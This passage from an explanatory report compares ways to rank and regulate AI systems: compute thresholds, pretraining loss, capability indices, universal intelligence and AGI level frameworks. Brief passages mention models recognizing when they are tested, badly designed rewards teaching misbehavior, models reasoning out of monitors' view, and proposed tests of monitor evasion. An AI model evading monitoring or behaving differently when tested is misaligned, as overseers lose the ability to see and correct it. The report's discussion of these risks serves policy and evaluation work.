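- MIRI, a nonprofit that works on AI risk, estimates 16-fold to 60-fold for 2023 to 2025.

MIRI's figure is higher partly because it includes the training that follows pretraining. It also measures how little compute later developers need to reach a level that someone else has already reached. The first developers to reach a level can't copy a finished model, so the compute they need may fall more slowly.

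Even the slowest estimated decline in compute requirements is a problem for a fixed compute threshold. Suppose a dangerous ability first appears in a model trained with 10^26 operations. If the compute needed falls threefold a year, a developer could reproduce that ability with 10^25 operations after about 25 months. At sixfold a year it would take about 15 months, and at 60-fold about seven months.

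Distillation, in which one model learns from another's output, also weakens the link between compute and capability. Phi-4 learned largely from text that other models wrote, especially OpenAI's GPT-4o, and its index score is slightly higher than GPT-4o's. The formula counts the operations that trained Phi-4 but not those that trained GPT-4o. A regulator could add the teacher's compute to the student's, but then every small model distilled from a large one would exceed the threshold, even if it was very weak.

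Reinforcement learning also complicates the ranking. The formula assumes a fixed collection of text, so an estimate based only on the size of the model and of its pretraining text omits all the operations spent on reinforcement learning. California's law does count them, but regulators still face the difficulty that an operation spent on reinforcement learning may add much more, or much less, capability than one spent on pretraining.

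Models also use compute after training, when they answer questions, at about two operations per parameter for each token. The example model would use 2 × 10^14 operations for an answer of 1,000 tokens, and 100 times as many if it first wrote 99,000 tokens of reasoning. Forethought's *Inference Scaling & the Log-x Chart* compares extra training to better intuition, and extra compute when answering to more methodical thought. Its chart for OpenAI's o1, an early model trained to reason at length, shows accuracy on a mathematics contest rising with both kinds of compute. The compute axes are logarithmic, so each further step in accuracy takes several times as much compute as the one before.

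More reasoning can raise a model's score, and so its rank, without any more training, as GPT-6 Astra's results on ARC-AGI-3's standard setup showed.

### Frontier models below the threshold

On December 4, 2026, Kaplan, now Anthropic's chief science officer, revealed that Anthropic had trained most of the Claude models it released that year with fewer than 10^26 operations. *Anthropic Publishes Claude's Loss Curve* (Faisal, 2026) reports that these include some of the models that advanced the frontier, and that outsiders had long overestimated how much compute they used. Anthropic's Sam McCandlish clarified that the figure includes reinforcement learning, according to *backslashN's Shortform* (backslashN, 2026), a discussion on the forum LessWrong.

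Vladimir Nesov pointed out in the same discussion that the largest models, such as Fable, could still have taken more than 10^26 operations to train. If so, Anthropic is a frontier developer under California's law, which covers any company that has trained a model above the threshold. But the law requires a report on each new frontier model, and the smaller Claude models wouldn't count as frontier models, however capable they are.

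According to 机器之心, Kaplan thinks a developer could stay at the frontier without any single training run exceeding 10^26. Since June 2026, Anthropic has asked for a threshold of 10^25. That would cover more of the strongest current models, but it will eventually miss some of the strongest future ones if algorithmic progress continues.

### Pretraining loss

Pretraining loss is closer to capability than compute is, because it measures what a model learned in pretraining rather than the resources a developer put into the model. Companies can calculate either one without choosing a set of tasks.

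To calculate the loss, researchers give a pretrained model text it hasn't seen and record the probability *p* it assigned to each token that came next. The loss is the average of −ln *p*. A model that always gives the right token a probability of 1/2 has a loss of 0.69. The loss is 1.39 if the probability is always 1/4, and 0 if it is always 1. Perplexity is *e* raised to the power of the loss, so a model with a loss of 0.69 has a perplexity of 2. Good predictions also allow a computer to store text in less space, by giving shorter codes to likelier tokens. *Perplexity and Intelligence* (Pachocki, 2026) therefore describes pretraining as "training a compressor".

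Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, published loss figures for the company's models in November 2026. GPT-3.5 had a loss of about 0.99 and GPT-4 about 0.91, and a model at about 0.76 began to produce major results in mathematics, according to overfeed.news' *OpenAI publishes Perplexity and Intelligence post* (2026). If these losses are natural logarithms averaged over tokens, the probability that the model typically gave to the right token rose from about 37% for GPT-3.5 to 47% for the model at 0.76. Such a small increase can matter because the last few percentage points depend on predicting the hard parts of a text, such as the next line of a difficult program.

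Pachocki proposed "common limits" on training, using loss and other measurements (quoted in Davidmanheim, 2026, *OpenAI proposes "common limits" for training, but*). Developers would commit not to go past a limit until they had reached a definite milestone in their ability to understand and monitor AI. Pachocki expects further transformative abilities at losses of about 0.68 to 0.70, but doesn't know which ones, and says that developers may not be testing for them yet. Developers could therefore use loss as a warning before anyone has designed the right test. Loss also covers a wide range of abilities, doesn't hit a ceiling as benchmarks do, and can be measured before reinforcement learning begins.

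METR, an independent organization that evaluates AI models, analyzed the figures for 13 of OpenAI's models. *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra, Denain and Cunningham, 2026) found that the loss fell by about 0.022 a year from 2022 to early 2026 and about 0.156 a year after that, roughly seven times as fast. OpenAI measured the loss on code from its own private codebase, which makes it less likely that the models had already seen it. But the sample was small, and the philosopher Toby Ord suspects that the shape of the curve is partly an artifact of the measurement, according to *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (Don't Worry About the Vase, 2026).

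Losses from different companies are hard to compare because the companies divide text into tokens differently. Two models might assign the same probability to a passage, with a total −ln *p* of 120. If the first divides the passage into 120 tokens, its loss per token is 1.0. If the second divides it into 200, its loss per token is 0.6. Davidmanheim points out that Anthropic uses many more tokens per word than OpenAI, so a simple comparison would make its models look further ahead than they are. Dividing the total by the number of characters instead would solve this if every company used the same text. But a public text might end up in a company's training data, and companies are unlikely to share their private code with competitors. An independent evaluator could keep a text private and test every model on it.

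### How a capability index works

Kaplan replied to Pachocki by comparing losses with scores on Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index. The index uses a method that Ho and colleagues designed to compare models that were given different tests. The method resembles item response theory, which psychologists developed for exams.

The method assigns each model an ability *C* and each benchmark a difficulty *D* and a slope *a*. It predicts the model's score as

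score = 1 / (1 + e^(−*a*(*C* − *D*)))

A model whose ability equals a benchmark's difficulty should score 50%. The slope determines how quickly scores rise as ability increases beyond that point. A computer searches for the abilities, difficulties and slopes that best fit all the known scores.

With both slopes set to 1, a small example needs only three models:

- Model A takes only an easy benchmark and scores 73%, so its ability is 1 unit above the easy benchmark's difficulty.
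- Model B takes only a hard benchmark and scores 50%, so its ability equals the hard benchmark's difficulty.
- Model C takes both, scoring 88% on the easy one and 27% on the hard one. Its ability is 2 units above the first difficulty and 1 below the second.

Model C's results put the two benchmarks 3 units apart in difficulty. B is therefore 2 units more capable than A, although the two were never tested on the same benchmark. The formula predicts that A would score about 12% on the hard benchmark and B about 95% on the easy one, so researchers can check it by running those two tests.

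The zero point and the size of a unit are arbitrary, as with degrees Celsius. Epoch AI sets Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150. The formula also assumes that every score reflects a single kind of ability, which is only roughly true. For example, Lee reports in *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering* that GPT-6 Astra leads Claude Fable 5.1 by 166 to 164 on Epoch AI's overall index but trails it by 164 to 167 on software engineering.

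Anthropic's version adds its own private benchmarks. According to notes on the index titled *Epoch AI*, the two versions' scores are not directly comparable because too few results connect the private benchmarks to the public ones. Fable 5.1 scores 164 on the public version and 174.6 on Anthropic's.

### Same loss, different capability

Kaplan mainly objects that loss leaves out reinforcement learning. The table gives his figures for some older models, as 机器之心 reports them. Each company measures loss on its own data and in its own units, so only losses from the same company are comparable.

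| Model | Company | Loss | Anthropic's index |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | OpenAI | 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | OpenAI | 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | OpenAI | 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | OpenAI | 0.876 | 137 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | Anthropic | 0.279 | 130 |
| Claude 3.6 Sonnet | Anthropic | 0.279 | 132.9 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | Anthropic | 0.279 | 140.5 |

GPT-4o and o3 have almost the same loss but are 22 points apart. GPT-4.5 has a lower loss than o3 but is less capable, so a limit on loss alone could have stopped GPT-4.5 and allowed o3. A low loss suggests that a model has at least a certain level of capability, but a model with a higher loss may also reach that level.

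These comparisons don't depend on Anthropic's private benchmarks. On Epoch AI's public index, GPT-4o scores 128, GPT-4.5 scores 137 and o3 scores 147, and the error ranges of the last two don't overlap. Don't Worry About the Vase observes that OpenAI's loss barely changed over the longer period from GPT-4 to GPT-5.2, while scores on the public index rose from 126 to 152.

But loss ranks Anthropic's recent models well. These are the figures for seven models from 2026, three of which Anthropic hasn't released.

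| Model | Loss | Anthropic's index |
|---|---|---|
| Fable 5 | 0.250 | 169.9 |
| Fable 5.1 | 0.248 | 174.6 |
| Opus 5.5 | 0.243 | 177.4 |
| Internal model, August | 0.238 | 175.8 |
| Fable 5.2 | 0.237 | 179.4 |
| Internal model, September | 0.231 | 181.8 |
| Internal model, November | 0.225 | 186.3 |

The two measures agree on 20 of the 21 possible pairs, differing only on Opus 5.5 and the August internal model. The seven models came from one company over a few months and probably had similar reinforcement learning, so they are the easiest case for loss. The older models are the harder case because OpenAI was introducing a new kind of training.

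Pachocki's proposal partly allows for this, since he wants limits that use "perplexity and other measurements". Kaplan's examples are a decisive objection to using loss as the only measure, but a much weaker objection to using it as one of several.

Kaplan also expects companies to distort a measure once it limits them. Developers normally make smaller and smaller adjustments to the weights toward the end of pretraining, which lowers the loss. They could change that schedule and make up the difference during reinforcement learning. The loss would be higher, but the finished product would be just as good, and customers don't pay for a low loss. Lowering a capability index is harder, because a company would have to sell a worse product or lie about its results.

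Kaplan also worries that a limit on pretraining would push companies toward smaller base models with heavier reinforcement learning. He considers this more dangerous because a badly designed reward can teach a model to misbehave. As evidence, he compares four Claude models that went through later training together. Their scores fell from 3.19 for the smallest to 2.67 for the largest on a measure of misaligned behavior, where lower is better. Kaplan calls this preliminary, partly because the largest model was also the best at recognizing tests. The comparison also varies the base model rather than the amount of reinforcement learning, so it doesn't directly test whether heavier reinforcement learning is more dangerous. OpenAI has the opposite worry, that stronger pretraining lets models do more without writing down their reasoning, which makes them harder to monitor.

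Kaplan would keep loss as an early warning and add a capability index for finished models, tests of whether a model can evade monitors, and a measure of how much AI is speeding up AI research. He wants independent evaluators inside the companies to check the results. This approach would be more informative than a compute threshold but slower and more expensive, and most of the measurements can't be made until the model exists.

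### What compute is still good for

Compute remains a reasonable way to decide which models to examine first. A regulator can't test every model, and one trained with 10^20 operations is very unlikely to be at the frontier. The threshold should be low enough to catch most of the models that need testing, and regulators should lower it as training methods improve. As the threshold falls, more developers will have to submit models that turn out to be harmless.

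Total compute also affects how quickly a company can improve its models. Kaplan still calls it "perhaps the most important resource" for AI research, because developers need it to run experiments, generate training data and do reinforcement learning. A company could train its best model with fewer than 10^26 operations after using far more to work out how.

Westover and Sheffield (2026) therefore propose limiting the total compute that companies use to improve capabilities, rather than the size of a single run, in *How should we define "capabilities activities" for the purpose of pacing?* Companies would have an incentive to relabel this work as safety research or product development, so Westover and Sheffield prefer a broad definition that wrongly counts some harmless work to a narrow one that misses important work. They exclude activities that take little compute. This makes the rule easier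 to enforce, but it would also leave unrestricted a good idea that needed only a few small experiments.

International agreements to slow AI development often rely on monitoring large clusters of chips. backslashN worries that Anthropic's figures weaken such agreements, because smaller, unmonitored clusters may soon be enough to train dangerous models. Nesov replied that this depends on how much compute the most dangerous abilities need. He guesses that Fable 5 took 3 × 10^26 operations. If methods have since become three times as efficient, matching it would take about 10^26 operations, or most of a year on 10,000 chips. Another threefold improvement would cut that time to about three months.

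## Ranking by generality and performance

Compute and pretraining loss are indirect measures of what an AI system can do. A more direct approach is to rank systems by generality (how many kinds of task they can do) and performance (how well they do them). This requires deciding which tasks to include, how much weight to give each one, and what to compare the results with.

### An ideal score

The most ambitious measure of generality includes every task that a computer could set. In *Universal Intelligence*, Legg and Hutter (2007) compared definitions of intelligence by psychologists and other experts, and concluded that the definitions share the idea of an "ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments".

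An environment can be a game, a puzzle or any other situation that responds to what an agent does. At each step the agent receives an observation and a reward, then chooses an action. Nobody explains the rules or the goal, so the agent has to work them out from the rewards, as an animal does in training. Its score, which Legg and Hutter call universal intelligence, is

Υ(π) = Σ 2^(−K(μ)) × V(π, μ)

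Here π is the agent, and the sum covers every environment μ that a computer could simulate. V(π, μ) is the total reward, at most 1, that the agent can expect to collect in μ. K(μ) is the Kolmogorov complexity of μ, the length in bits of the shortest program that describes it. Each extra bit halves the environment's weight in the sum.

The weights can't all be equal, because there are infinitely many environments. Legg and Hutter give simpler ones more weight because of Occam's razor, the principle of preferring the simplest explanation that fits the evidence. For example, most people continue the sequence 2, 4, 6, 8 with 10, which IQ tests count as the right answer, although a more complicated formula also fits and gives 58. Because the weights are unequal, the no-free-lunch theorems, which hold when all possibilities are equally likely, don't apply.

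Suppose there were only three environments: two simple games with complexities of 2 and 3 bits, and chess, with a complexity of 20 bits. Their weights would be 1/4, 1/8 and about 1/1,000,000. A basic learner that earns half the available reward in each simple game and none at chess would score about 0.19. Deep Blue, which earns all of the reward at chess but can't play the other games, would score about 0.000001.

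A high score requires learning because the agent doesn't know in advance which environment it will face. For example, one two-button game might pay out whenever the agent switches buttons, and another whenever it doesn't. No fixed habit does well at both, so the agent has to notice what earns rewards and change its behavior. In Legg and Hutter's version of the switching game, the available payout halves with each move. After ten moves, less than 1% of the total is left to win, so the agent also has to learn quickly.

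Legg and Hutter score an agent only on its results, so even an impossibly large table that listed the best action for every possible history would score high. Learning affects the score only through those results, whereas Denning and Lewis classify machines by how they learn.

Universal intelligence is a single number, so it can rank any two agents, including pairs that learning power leaves unranked. But nobody can calculate it exactly, because there are infinitely many environments, the agent's time in each may never end, and no program can compute Kolmogorov complexity in general. Legg and Veness (2011), in *An Approximation of the Universal Intelligence Measure*, describe the score as "only asymptotically computable", meaning that a computer can produce better and better approximations, but there is no way to tell how close they are.

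The score also depends on the programming language used to measure program length. Changing the language changes every complexity by at most a fixed number of bits, but a 20-bit change multiplies or divides a weight by about a million. If the language had a very short command for chess, chess could outweigh both simple games in the example, and Deep Blue would beat the learner. Legg and Hutter expected such effects to be minor for highly intelligent machines, as long as the language was simple. But Leike and Hutter (2015), in *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality*, showed that the measure is "entirely subjective", because someone can choose the language to get the result they want.

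Even if everyone agreed on a language, very simple environments would dominate the score. *Measuring universal intelligence* (Hernández-Orallo and Dowe, 2010) estimates that the 16 or so environments with complexities of 4 bits or less would carry about 95% of the weight. *Intelligence via ultrafilters* (2019) also objects that almost all environments have a complexity above 100 yet hardly affect the score. An agent that solved very hard problems but was careless with trivial ones would therefore score badly. *A Decision Theoretic Perspective on Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) supports measuring performance across many environments but rejects the appeal to Occam's razor.

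### A test that can stop at any time

Hernández-Orallo and Dowe designed a practical version, the anytime test, which an examiner could give to a person, an ape or a program and stop at any moment. They made four main changes:

- They measure an environment's complexity by the length of its program plus the logarithm of the longest time it takes to respond. With a limit on the number of steps, a computer can calculate this.
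- Rewards range from −1 to 1, and an agent that acts at random must average 0. Legg and Hutter's rewards are never negative, so even a random agent accumulates some.
- The agent must always be able to affect its future rewards. An environment that pays the same whatever the agent does can't distinguish a good agent from a bad one.
- The test adapts to the agent's ability and never uses the same environment twice, so the agent can't simply memorize answers.

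The test starts with the simplest environments and allows a millionth of a second for each. After every environment it increases the time by half and updates the complexity level, ξ:

new ξ = ξ + ξ × (average reward) / 2

An agent at level 10 that averages a reward of 0.4 moves up to level 12, and one that averages −0.4 drops to level 8. The first 34 environments take about two seconds altogether, and the agent then has nearly a second for the next one, which is long enough for a person to begin to respond. The final score is the average reward across all the environments. An agent can't inflate its score by staying with easy environments, because good results move it up and only negative rewards bring it back down.

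In *Comparing humans and AI agents*, Insa-Cabrera, Dowe and colleagues (2011) tried a simplified version without the adaptive part. They tested 20 people from a university department and Q-learning, a basic reinforcement learning program, in seven small environments each. The player moved between cells while two characters, Good and Evil, followed repeating patterns and left positive and negative rewards. Players had to work out which character was which.

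The program averaged 0.259 and the people averaged 0.237, a difference that wasn't statistically significant. The researchers didn't think Q-learning was very intelligent, so they concluded that their test probably wasn't general enough. They had also tuned the program for this kind of environment. Legg and Hutter's formula includes all tasks, but the result of a test with seven environments depends heavily on which seven the researchers choose.

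### Google DeepMind's matrix

Legg later helped to write the best-known set of levels based on generality and performance. Morris, Sohl-Dickstein and colleagues (2023), in *Position: Levels of AGI*, which appeared at the machine learning conference ICML in 2024, reviewed nine definitions of AGI and related ideas. From these they drew six principles for a good definition:

1. It should concern what a system can do, and not the process by which it does it.
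2. It should include both generality and performance. A chatbot that can attempt any topic but often gets it wrong isn't enough.
3. It should cover cognitive and metacognitive tasks. Metacognitive tasks include learning new skills and knowing when to ask for help. Physical tasks add to a system's generality but aren't necessary.
4. It should depend on a system's potential, whether or not anyone has deployed it. Otherwise a law against using a system could prevent it from counting as AGI.
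5. It should rely on realistic tasks that people value, even if these are harder to score than standard benchmarks.
6. It should describe a path with several levels, as the driving levels do, and not just an endpoint.

The resulting matrix has a row for each level of performance and two columns for generality, narrow and general. Narrow systems handle a clearly defined task or set of tasks, while general systems handle a wide range of non-physical tasks, including metacognitive ones. The examples in the matrix are from September 2023.

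| Level | Performance | Narrow systems | General systems |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0. No AI | – | Calculator software | Human workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk |
| 1. Emerging | Equal to or somewhat better than an unskilled person | Simple rule-based systems | ChatGPT, Bard, Llama 2, Gemini |
| 2. Competent | At least the 50th percentile of skilled adults | Siri, Alexa, Watson | None |
| 3. Expert | At least the 90th percentile | Grammarly, DALL-E 2 | None |
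| 4. Virtuoso | At least the 99th percentile | Deep Blue, AlphaGo | None |
| 5. Superhuman | Better than everyone | AlphaFold, AlphaZero, Stockfish | None (this would be superintelligence) |

Morris and colleagues have since renamed level 4 "Exceptional". A general system must reach a level's threshold on most cognitive tasks to be rated at that level. In 2023 they rated chatbots Competent at short essays and simple programming but only Emerging at most other things, including mathematics and factual accuracy, so they classified them as "Emerging AGI". They called these ratings approximate, and the ratings are now mainly of historical interest.

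The matrix puts Deep Blue at level 4 because it played chess better than nearly all skilled players. Denning and Lewis put it at level 1, and Legg and Hutter give it a very low score, but all three descriptions are reasonable.

The matrix has two dimensions, so it gives only a partial order. AlphaZero, for example, ranks above ChatGPT on performance and below it on generality. Systems within one column have a total order, so comparing only general systems avoids the problem, but someone then has to decide which systems are general. According to *Defining AI Agents* (2026), Kasirzadeh and Gabriel (2025) object that the matrix treats generality as binary, and propose five levels based on the breadth of tasks an agent has mastered. A system that could do all the work of a law firm but nothing else would fit somewhere in the middle of such a scale. In the matrix, it would share a column either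 with a chess program or with a system that can do almost everything.

### Why a ranking by results still includes learning

Morris and colleagues give practical reasons for ignoring how a system works. There is no agreed test for consciousness or understanding, so a definition that required them would be impossible to apply. Transformers have succeeded without learning as people do, so resemblance to the brain doesn't seem necessary. A system's capabilities are easier to measure and matter more for its effects on the world. They accept that better tools for examining the inside of models might one day make it useful to measure how models work.

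Morris and colleagues take almost the opposite approach to Denning and Lewis. If a developer replaced a trained network with hand-written rules that gave exactly the same answers, Denning and Lewis would move the system down to level 1, while Morris and colleagues would leave its ranking unchanged.

Yet they call the ability to learn new skills "essential to generality" and expect that it could speed up a system's progress to the next level. Developers can't prepare a system for every use in advance, so a system meant to handle a wide range of tasks will have to learn some of them itself.

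An examiner can test learning like any other ability, so there is no contradiction here. The examiner teaches the system an unfamiliar skill and checks whether it has improved, without looking at what changed inside it. But the definition leaves out details the test needs, such as how much teaching the system gets and how long it must remember the skill. Denning and Lewis's phrase "a reasonable time" leaves much the same gaps. Chollet's skill-acquisition efficiency accounts for the amount of teaching, but not for how long the skill lasts.

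### Which tasks, and how many

Morris and colleagues did not propose a benchmark, saying that the work was too complex for one group and needed people from many organizations and disciplines. They left open which tasks to include but suggested covering language, mathematics, logic, spatial reasoning, social skills, creativity and learning, with some open-ended tasks that people would have to judge. Google DeepMind returned to the question in 2026 with a framework of separate cognitive abilities.

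The benchmark also needs a definition of "most". Suppose it has 100 tasks, and a system reaches the 99th percentile of skilled adults on 60 of them, the 50th percentile on 25, and only the level of an unskilled person on the other 15. Its level depends on the share of tasks it has to pass:

| Share of tasks required | Tasks at or above the threshold | Level |
|---|---|---|
| More than half | 60 at the 99th percentile | 4 (Virtuoso) |
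| 80% | 85 at the 50th percentile | 2 (Competent) |
| 90% | 100 at the level of an unskilled person | 1 (Emerging) |

Morris and colleagues expected the right share to be very high but probably below 100%, since people also have weaknesses. They declined to give a number and called it an open research question. The three levels in the example differ enough to change whether people would say AGI had arrived.

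Dividing the tasks differently would also change the result. If one of the system's 15 weak tasks were split into ten, the system would reach the 50th percentile on only 85 of 109 tasks, or 78%, and would no longer be Competent under the 80% rule.

Another option is to average the scores, but the result depends on the kind of average. *A Coherence-Based Measure of AGI* (2025) gives an example from a test of general knowledge, in which GPT-4 scored 100 in four subjects and 0 in the fifth, culture. The ordinary average is 80, but the geometric average is only 6.3. The geometric average is the fifth root of the five scores multiplied together, so one very low score greatly lowers the result. A score of exactly 0 would make it 0, so the calculation replaces the 0 with a tiny positive number. The published figure implies 0.0001, and using 0.01 instead would give about 16. GPT-5 scored 50 in culture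 and 100 in the other subjects, so its ordinary and geometric averages are much closer, at 90 and 87.

An ordinary average suits a user who can avoid a system's weak subjects, but if one bad failure can ruin the rest of the work, it is better to use a geometric average or a rule that requires success on nearly every task.

Morris and colleagues wanted a "living benchmark", to which testers would keep adding tasks. To show that a system is not at a level, testers would look for things that people can typically do but the system can't. If they searched hard and found only rare or highly specialized failures, they could treat the system as having reached the level. The new tasks would make it difficult for developers to train only on the test. They could also lower the level of a system that hadn't changed, so every level would be provisional.

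### Which adults

The thresholds from level 2 up are based on comparison with adults who have the relevant skill. For a test of written English, for example, these are adults who are literate and fluent in English. Level 1 is based on comparison with unskilled people.

A system's level can depend more on the comparison group than on the system's ability. Suppose 20 adults in every 1,000 can translate a Japanese contract, and a system does it better than ten of them. The system is at the 50th percentile of skilled adults, which makes it Competent (level 2). If all adults counted, it would be at level 4, because it also does better than the 980 who can't translate the contract, and so beats 990 of the 1,000.

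Morris and colleagues don't always follow their own rule. They rated DALL-E 2, an image generator, at the Expert level because its images were better than most people could draw. But most people have little skill at drawing, and the rule requires a comparison with illustrators, against whom DALL-E 2 might have done much worse.

*A Definition of AGI* (2025) instead compares AI with a "well-educated adult", a single imaginary person with a broad education. Comparing AI with people who have the skill each task requires sets a much higher standard, because the comparison group changes from task to task. A system at the 50th percentile of skilled adults on most cognitive tasks would match the average lawyer, programmer, accountant and translator in their own fields. If the benchmark contains many specialized tasks, no human has ever had the range of skills needed to reach the modestly named "Competent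 AGI" level.

Aguilera Briones points out that phrases such as "better than the average human" also leave out the conditions of the comparison, including how much access and effort each side gets. Morris and colleagues consider one such condition, whether people may use tools. They think a fair comparison for a self-driving car might be a person driving a car with modern safety features, since that is the realistic alternative. By the same reasoning, many office workers should have an AI assistant during the test. The human standard would then rise each time the assistants improved, and a system could drop to a lower level because a rival released a better assistant.

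The standard could also fall. Morris and colleagues list de-skilling, in which people lose abilities because they rely on AI, as a risk of AI tools. If translators got worse through lack of practice, the same translation program would rank at a higher percentile.

### Above some people and below others

A percentile works best when people and machines have roughly similar patterns of ability, and they don't. *Evaluating Cognitive Age Alignment in Interactive AI Agents* (2026) compared GPT-5.4 with children of several ages. Overall, the model scored 0.13 standard deviations above the average for 13-year-olds. If scores follow a bell curve, that is about the 55th percentile, which makes the model look like an ordinary 13-year-old. But the overall score describes neither its knowledge, which was 2.93 standard deviations above average, nor its visual and abstract reasoning, which was 3.20 below.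 On the same assumption, fewer than one child in 500 would do as well on knowledge, and fewer than one in 1,000 would do as badly on reasoning.

Levels of AGI avoids that mistake by setting a minimum for most tasks, so strength in one area can't make up for weakness in many others. But a single level doesn't show how far a system exceeds the minimum. Morris and colleagues therefore recommend that developers publish the full mix of levels each model reaches across tasks. That record would be much more useful than a single level to someone choosing a system for a particular job or worried about one dangerous skill.

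Percentiles also can't distinguish between systems that outperform every person. If one chess program beats every human player and a second program always beats the first, both are rated Superhuman. Morris and colleagues include tasks that no person can do, such as communicating with animals. The first machine to do this, however badly, would outperform everyone.

Legg and Hutter anticipated this problem in 2007. They rejected scores like IQ for machines and wanted an absolute scale, because such scores only compare an individual with a group. Some machines could be many orders of magnitude better than others, and the group would keep changing as technology advanced.

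*Artificiality's First Exam* (Hernández-Orallo, 2026) tries to measure how difficult a test question is. Each question gives the start of a sequence, such as Italy, Slovenia, Croatia, Bosnia and Herzegovina, Montenegro. The test-taker has to find the pattern, here Mediterranean countries clockwise from Italy, and continue it. The difficulty is the number of bits it takes to describe the pattern to a small language model that has seen the sequence, plus the logarithm of the number of steps the model takes to apply it. Descriptions to which the model assigns a lower probability take more bits, and each extra bit doubles the expected search for the answer. An examiner can therefore estimate the difficulty of a question that no person or machine has yet solved.

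In a trial, twelve language models did worse on questions with higher estimated difficulty (rank correlation −0.79). Their abilities correlated at 0.76 with their scores on the Epoch Capabilities Index. These are good results for a new scale, though from a small group of models.

The scale still depends on a reference machine, as universal intelligence does. But the machine is now a language model trained on human writing, so a pattern counts as simple if it is easy to describe in human terms. This choice is less arbitrary than an abstract programming language, though it makes the scale more dependent on people. The larger limitation is that the test has only one kind of task, continuing a sequence, so it can measure performance above the human range but can't show generality.

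### A system that knows a lot and learns little

Suppose a language model performs above the 90th percentile of skilled adults on 970 of 1,000 tasks. Its weights are fixed, and it keeps no notes. It can follow an unfamiliar procedure while the instructions are in its context, but it has to start again in the next session.

The model has little learning power if we count only what it can learn after deployment. A much weaker system would outrank it under Denning and Lewis's 2024 definition if that system could pick up a new trade in a month and remember it, because it could then learn tasks that the model can't. Legg and Hutter would partly agree with this ranking. They say that solving a difficult problem immediately is a matter of experience rather than intelligence, and that a child may learn faster than an adult who makes fewer mistakes.

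Levels of AGI would place the model much higher, but where depends on how the benchmark treats learning. If learning a new skill is one of the 1,000 tasks, the model can fail it and still be an Expert AGI. If learning is compulsory, the model would count only as an Expert Narrow AI, alongside a grammar checker, which would be absurd for a system with 970 expert skills. The model might pass, though, if it has to retain the skill only until the end of the session. Morris and colleagues ask whether metacognitive tasks should be compulsory but leave the question open.

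The living benchmark would test learning even if no learning task were compulsory. Suppose it starts with 1,000 tasks, the pass mark for an Expert AGI is 90%, and testers add 100 tasks a year that depend on events since the model was trained. A model that passes 97% of the original tasks but fails all the new ones would fall to 88% after one year. It would lose its Expert rating even though it could still do everything it could before, while a system that kept learning could keep that rating.

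## Separate scales for separate abilities

No single level describes a system that is an expert at almost everything but can't learn. The alternative is a capability profile, which rates each ability on its own scale. Google DeepMind, the OECD and a group led by the Center for AI Safety have each designed one.

### Google DeepMind's ten faculties

*Measuring Progress Toward AGI* (Burnell, Yamamori and colleagues, 2026) divides cognition into ten faculties drawn from psychology and neuroscience. Eight are basic: perception, generation (producing text, speech or actions), attention, learning, memory, reasoning, metacognition (monitoring one's own thinking) and executive functions, such as planning. The other two, problem solving and social cognition, combine several of these. Legg and Morris, who worked on Google DeepMind's earlier levels, also contributed to the paper.

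They propose testing a system in three stages:

1. Examiners give it a wide range of tasks, each aimed at a particular faculty. The tasks stay secret so that developers can't train on them, and an independent group checks the tasks and the results.
2. A large sample of people does the same tasks under the same conditions. The sample represents adults with at least the equivalent of a high school education.
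3. For each faculty, the examiners work out what percentage of the people the system outperforms. The ten percentages are its profile.

Google DeepMind's earlier levels compared AI with adults who have the relevant skill. The new comparison group is broader and usually easier to beat, so the two sets of percentiles aren't interchangeable.

Burnell and colleagues expect a system that is above the median on all ten faculties to perform well in many real situations. If people's scores follow bell curves and every pair of faculties has a correlation of 0.5, only one adult in 11 meets that standard. If the faculties were unrelated, about one in 1,000 would.

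Their description of learning has six parts, including forming concepts, learning from rewards, learning by watching others and learning languages. A system fails at learning if it can't take in a new fact, and at memory if it takes the fact in but later loses it. They note that many current systems learn only during training or within their context, and think a robust system should also keep what it learns.

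But they find large gaps in the existing tests of learning, metacognition, attention and social cognition. Nobody can yet fill in a reliable profile, and the three they publish are for imaginary systems. Learning, the property Denning and Lewis rank by, is therefore one of the hardest to score.

### Ten domains worth 10% each

*A Definition of AGI*, by Dan Hendrycks of the Center for AI Safety and colleagues, does include scores for real models. The abilities it scores come from the Cattell-Horn-Carroll theory of human intelligence, which psychologists developed by studying which test scores tend to rise and fall together. The theory has general intelligence at the top, broad abilities such as reasoning in the middle, and dozens of narrow abilities at the bottom. According to *A minimal dynamical model of human-AI cognitive coevolution* (2026), one standard version has 16 broad abilities,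 and Hendrycks's group left out six physical or sensory ones.

The group ended up with ten domains, each worth ten points. A total of 100 counts as AGI.

| Domain | GPT-4 (2023) | GPT-5 (2025) |
|---|---|---|
| General knowledge | 8 | 9 |
| Reading and writing | 6 | 10 |
| Mathematics | 4 | 10 |
| On-the-spot reasoning | 0 | 7 |
| Working memory | 2 | 4 |
| Storing long-term memories | 0 | 0 |
| Retrieving long-term memories | 4 | 4 |
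| Visual processing | 0 | 4 |
| Auditory processing | 0 | 6 |
| Speed | 3 | 3 |
| **Total** | **27** | **57** |

The website for *A Definition of AGI* features the same two models. These totals record progress up to 2025 and could be far too low for the models of late 2026.

The zeros for storing memories come from tasks that need lasting learning. For example, an examiner might ask the system for the name of someone it met yesterday, or for the main conflict in a film it saw last weekend. Hendrycks and colleagues call some ways of making up for this weakness "capability contortions". In one of these, developers give a model a very long context so that it can reread everything relevant, but this takes a lot of computation and doesn't work for tasks that need weeks of accumulated information.

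A system that kept good notes might pass these tests without any change to its weights. Whether it should get the points depends on whether the score is for the model or for the whole system. Hendrycks's group worries that search tools hide a lack of memory. Burnell's group would test the system with its built-in tools, because the parts are increasingly hard to separate, and would give human test-takers the same tools. They accept that if a system can look up a historical event, a question about that event tests its web searching and not its memory.

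The equal weights are also debatable. Aguilera Briones points out that the psychological theory specifies the list of abilities but not how much each should count for a machine, or how to combine them. Three of the ten domains are kinds of memory, so memory makes up 30% of the total and on-the-spot reasoning only 10%. If the three memory domains counted as one, GPT-5's total would rise from 57% to about 65%. Hendrycks and colleagues accept that other weights could be reasonable and warn that a system could score 90% overall with a form of "amnesia". They recommend publishing the profile with the total.

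### The OECD's nine scales

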